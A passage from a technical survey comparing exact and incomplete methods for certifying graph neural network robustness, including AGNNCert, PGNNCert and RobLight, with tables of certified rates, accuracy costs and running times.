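changes, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With 30 subgraphs and a vote of 21 to 9, the answer survives at least five changes. A sixth could produce a tie.

An injected node, such as a fake account, can have many edges, and each could change a different vote. A second version of AGNNCert therefore treats every edge as two directed edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges into the same subgraph. An injected node then changes at most one vote, however many edges it has. This doesn't cover the fraudster who reviews one more product, because that user is the target and already exists. Each new edge therefore counts as a separate change.

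Li and Wang report that about 70% of test nodes remain certified and correctly classified after 200 changes. The number of certified changes can never exceed half the number of subgraphs, so certifying 200 changes takes at least 400 subgraphs. In a graph the size of Cora, each subgraph would contain about 14 of the 5,429 edges, and a typical node would have no neighbours in nearly all of them. Most votes would then depend only on the node's own attributes, so the classifier resists edge changes largely because it makes little use of the edges.

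That may be a reasonable trade-off where attributes are informative. At the default settings, accuracy with a GCN fell from 73% to 70% or 68% on Cora and from 71% to 66% or 65% on MUTAG, depending on the version of the method. The method also scales to far larger graphs than any other in this section. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products with more than 50 million edges, using 80 subgraphs raised the test time from 1.1 to 107 seconds and lowered accuracy from 72% to 68%.

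Li, Pang and colleagues, in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), apply the same idea to training. Their method, PGNNCert, splits the training graphs into groups and trains a separate classifier on each, so that a poisoned edge affects only a few of them. The table gives the share of test graphs that are certified and correctly classified with the edge-based version:

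| Dataset | No changes | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 74% | 52% | 26% | 0% |
| DD (also proteins) | 79% | 58% | 33% | 6% |

PGNNCert covers changes to nodes, edges and attributes in the training data, whereas the exact certificates of Sabanayagam and colleagues cover flipped labels. PGNNCert also works for networks of finite width instead of infinitely wide ones, but the developer has to train 50 or 60 of them. The bound can be quite conservative. In one test on Cora, Li and colleagues let a known attack make 40 changes, past the certified limit of 25, and accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%.

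### Why the certified rates don't compare

RobLight found that, for 580 of Cora's 2,708 nodes, deleting a single edge changes the class predicted by a four-layer network. AGNNCert certifies most nodes against 200 changes. Both results can be true because they concern different classifiers. In AGNNCert's voting classifier, a node's class may win by 21 votes to 9 and survive five changes, while a single change alters the prediction of the original network, which takes the whole graph as input.

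The two figures also measure different things. Li and Wang count a node only if the voting classifier labels it correctly. An exact verifier's share of robust nodes can include misclassified nodes whose predictions no attack can change. A developer choosing between the two systems could compare them by the share of nodes whose predictions are correct and provably stay correct under the same attack, but none of these papers makes that comparison.

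The formula for M is itself incomplete. It assumes that every changed subgraph switches its vote to the runner-up, which may be impossible. An exact verifier could in principle analyse the votes and prove that the voting classifier's prediction stays the same under more than M changes.

### Side by side with exact methods

The table uses the largest or most typical results for each method. Times are not comparable between rows because the hardware, networks and attacks differ.

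| Method | Certifies | Changes covered | Largest graph tested | Example of running time | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobLight (exact) | Trained network | Edges | 3,312 nodes | 0.2 s per Cora task | 0.1% on Cora |
| GNNev (exact) | Trained network | Edges, attributes | 45,954 nodes | 23 s per solved Cora task | 25% on Cora |
| Polynomial zonotopes | Trained network | Edges, attributes | 2,708 nodes | 53 s per ENZYMES graph | At most 10% on ENZYMES |
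| Polyhedra | Trained network | Binary attributes | 19,171 nodes | Faster than dual | 12% on PubMed |
| Star sets | Trained network | Node and edge attributes | 118 nodes | Under 90 s | Not reported separately |
| AGNNCert | Voting classifier | Edges, nodes, attributes | 2.4 million nodes | 107 s for all test nodes | Not reported |

The exact figures for Cora come from four-layer networks with sum aggregation, and the ENZYMES figures from a three-layer GCN.

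Exact and incomplete GNN verifiers have no shared benchmark. Even where both use ENZYMES, the exact experiments verify ReLU networks with GraphSAGE layers under an edge budget, while Ladner and colleagues verify GCNs with tanh activations, changing attributes and no budget. GNNev also can't reproduce the attack that Chen and colleagues study, because it limits each attribute's range but not how many attributes change. Running the incomplete methods on the fixed-graph networks that exact tools can solve would be a useful first step. The difference between the two results would directly measure the lost precision.

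### Combining a cheap bound with branching

In the example with two equal ReLUs, the relaxation gave a margin of −0.17. Splitting the problem at y = 0 removes the error. If y is negative or zero, both ReLUs output 0, and if y is positive, both output y. The margin is 0.5 in each half, so two quickly computed bounds are enough to prove that it is always positive.

Lu and colleagues apply the same principle to edges in RobLight, whose bounds are little more than plain intervals. But Ladner and colleagues argue that branching with intervals would take far too long on their problems. The attributes probably explain the difference. If they are fixed, deciding every edge leaves a single graph to run the network on, but if they vary, intervals stay loose even after every edge is decided, so the search also has to split ReLUs or attribute ranges.

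For tanh, which has no linear pieces, a verifier can keep splitting the input range and tightening the bounds. This eventually settles any case with a margin clearly above or below zero, but the verifier could keep splitting forever if the margin is exactly zero.

The sensible order is to try an attack, then a fast-to-compute bound, and to branch only on the instances that neither settles. On property 4 of the aircraft benchmark, the approximate mode settled 12 of the 20 instances in about a second each, so only the other eight would have needed the exact mode. A tighter bound such as a polynomial zonotope could reduce the number of subproblems further, but each subproblem would take longer, and nobody seems to have tested this trade-off for GNNs.

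Branching can't turn smoothing or voting into a proof about the original network, because neither one starts from a bound on that network's margin.

### When each is worth using

The argument for exact methods is strongest when someone has to act on the answer for a particular case. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", a grid operator has to treat a possibly safe prediction as unsafe or ask for a slower check, whereas an exact verifier determines whthe prediction is safe. Researchers also need exact answers to tell whether a low certified rate comes from a fragile network or a loose bound.

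Incomplete methods are useful for cases that exact tools can't handle, such as GCNs whose edges change, smooth activation functions, ten-layer networks and graphs with millions of nodes. Exact tools can also run out of time before giving an answer, as GNNev did on most ENZYMES graphs at a budget of 5. Training requires new bounds after every weight update, so only a fast method is practical.

The choice also depends on whether the classifier can still be changed. A developer who can redesign it can adopt voting and accept a small loss of accuracy in return for a guarantee on a very large graph. An auditor assessing a network already in use can't replace it, and so needs a method that bounds or searches that network.
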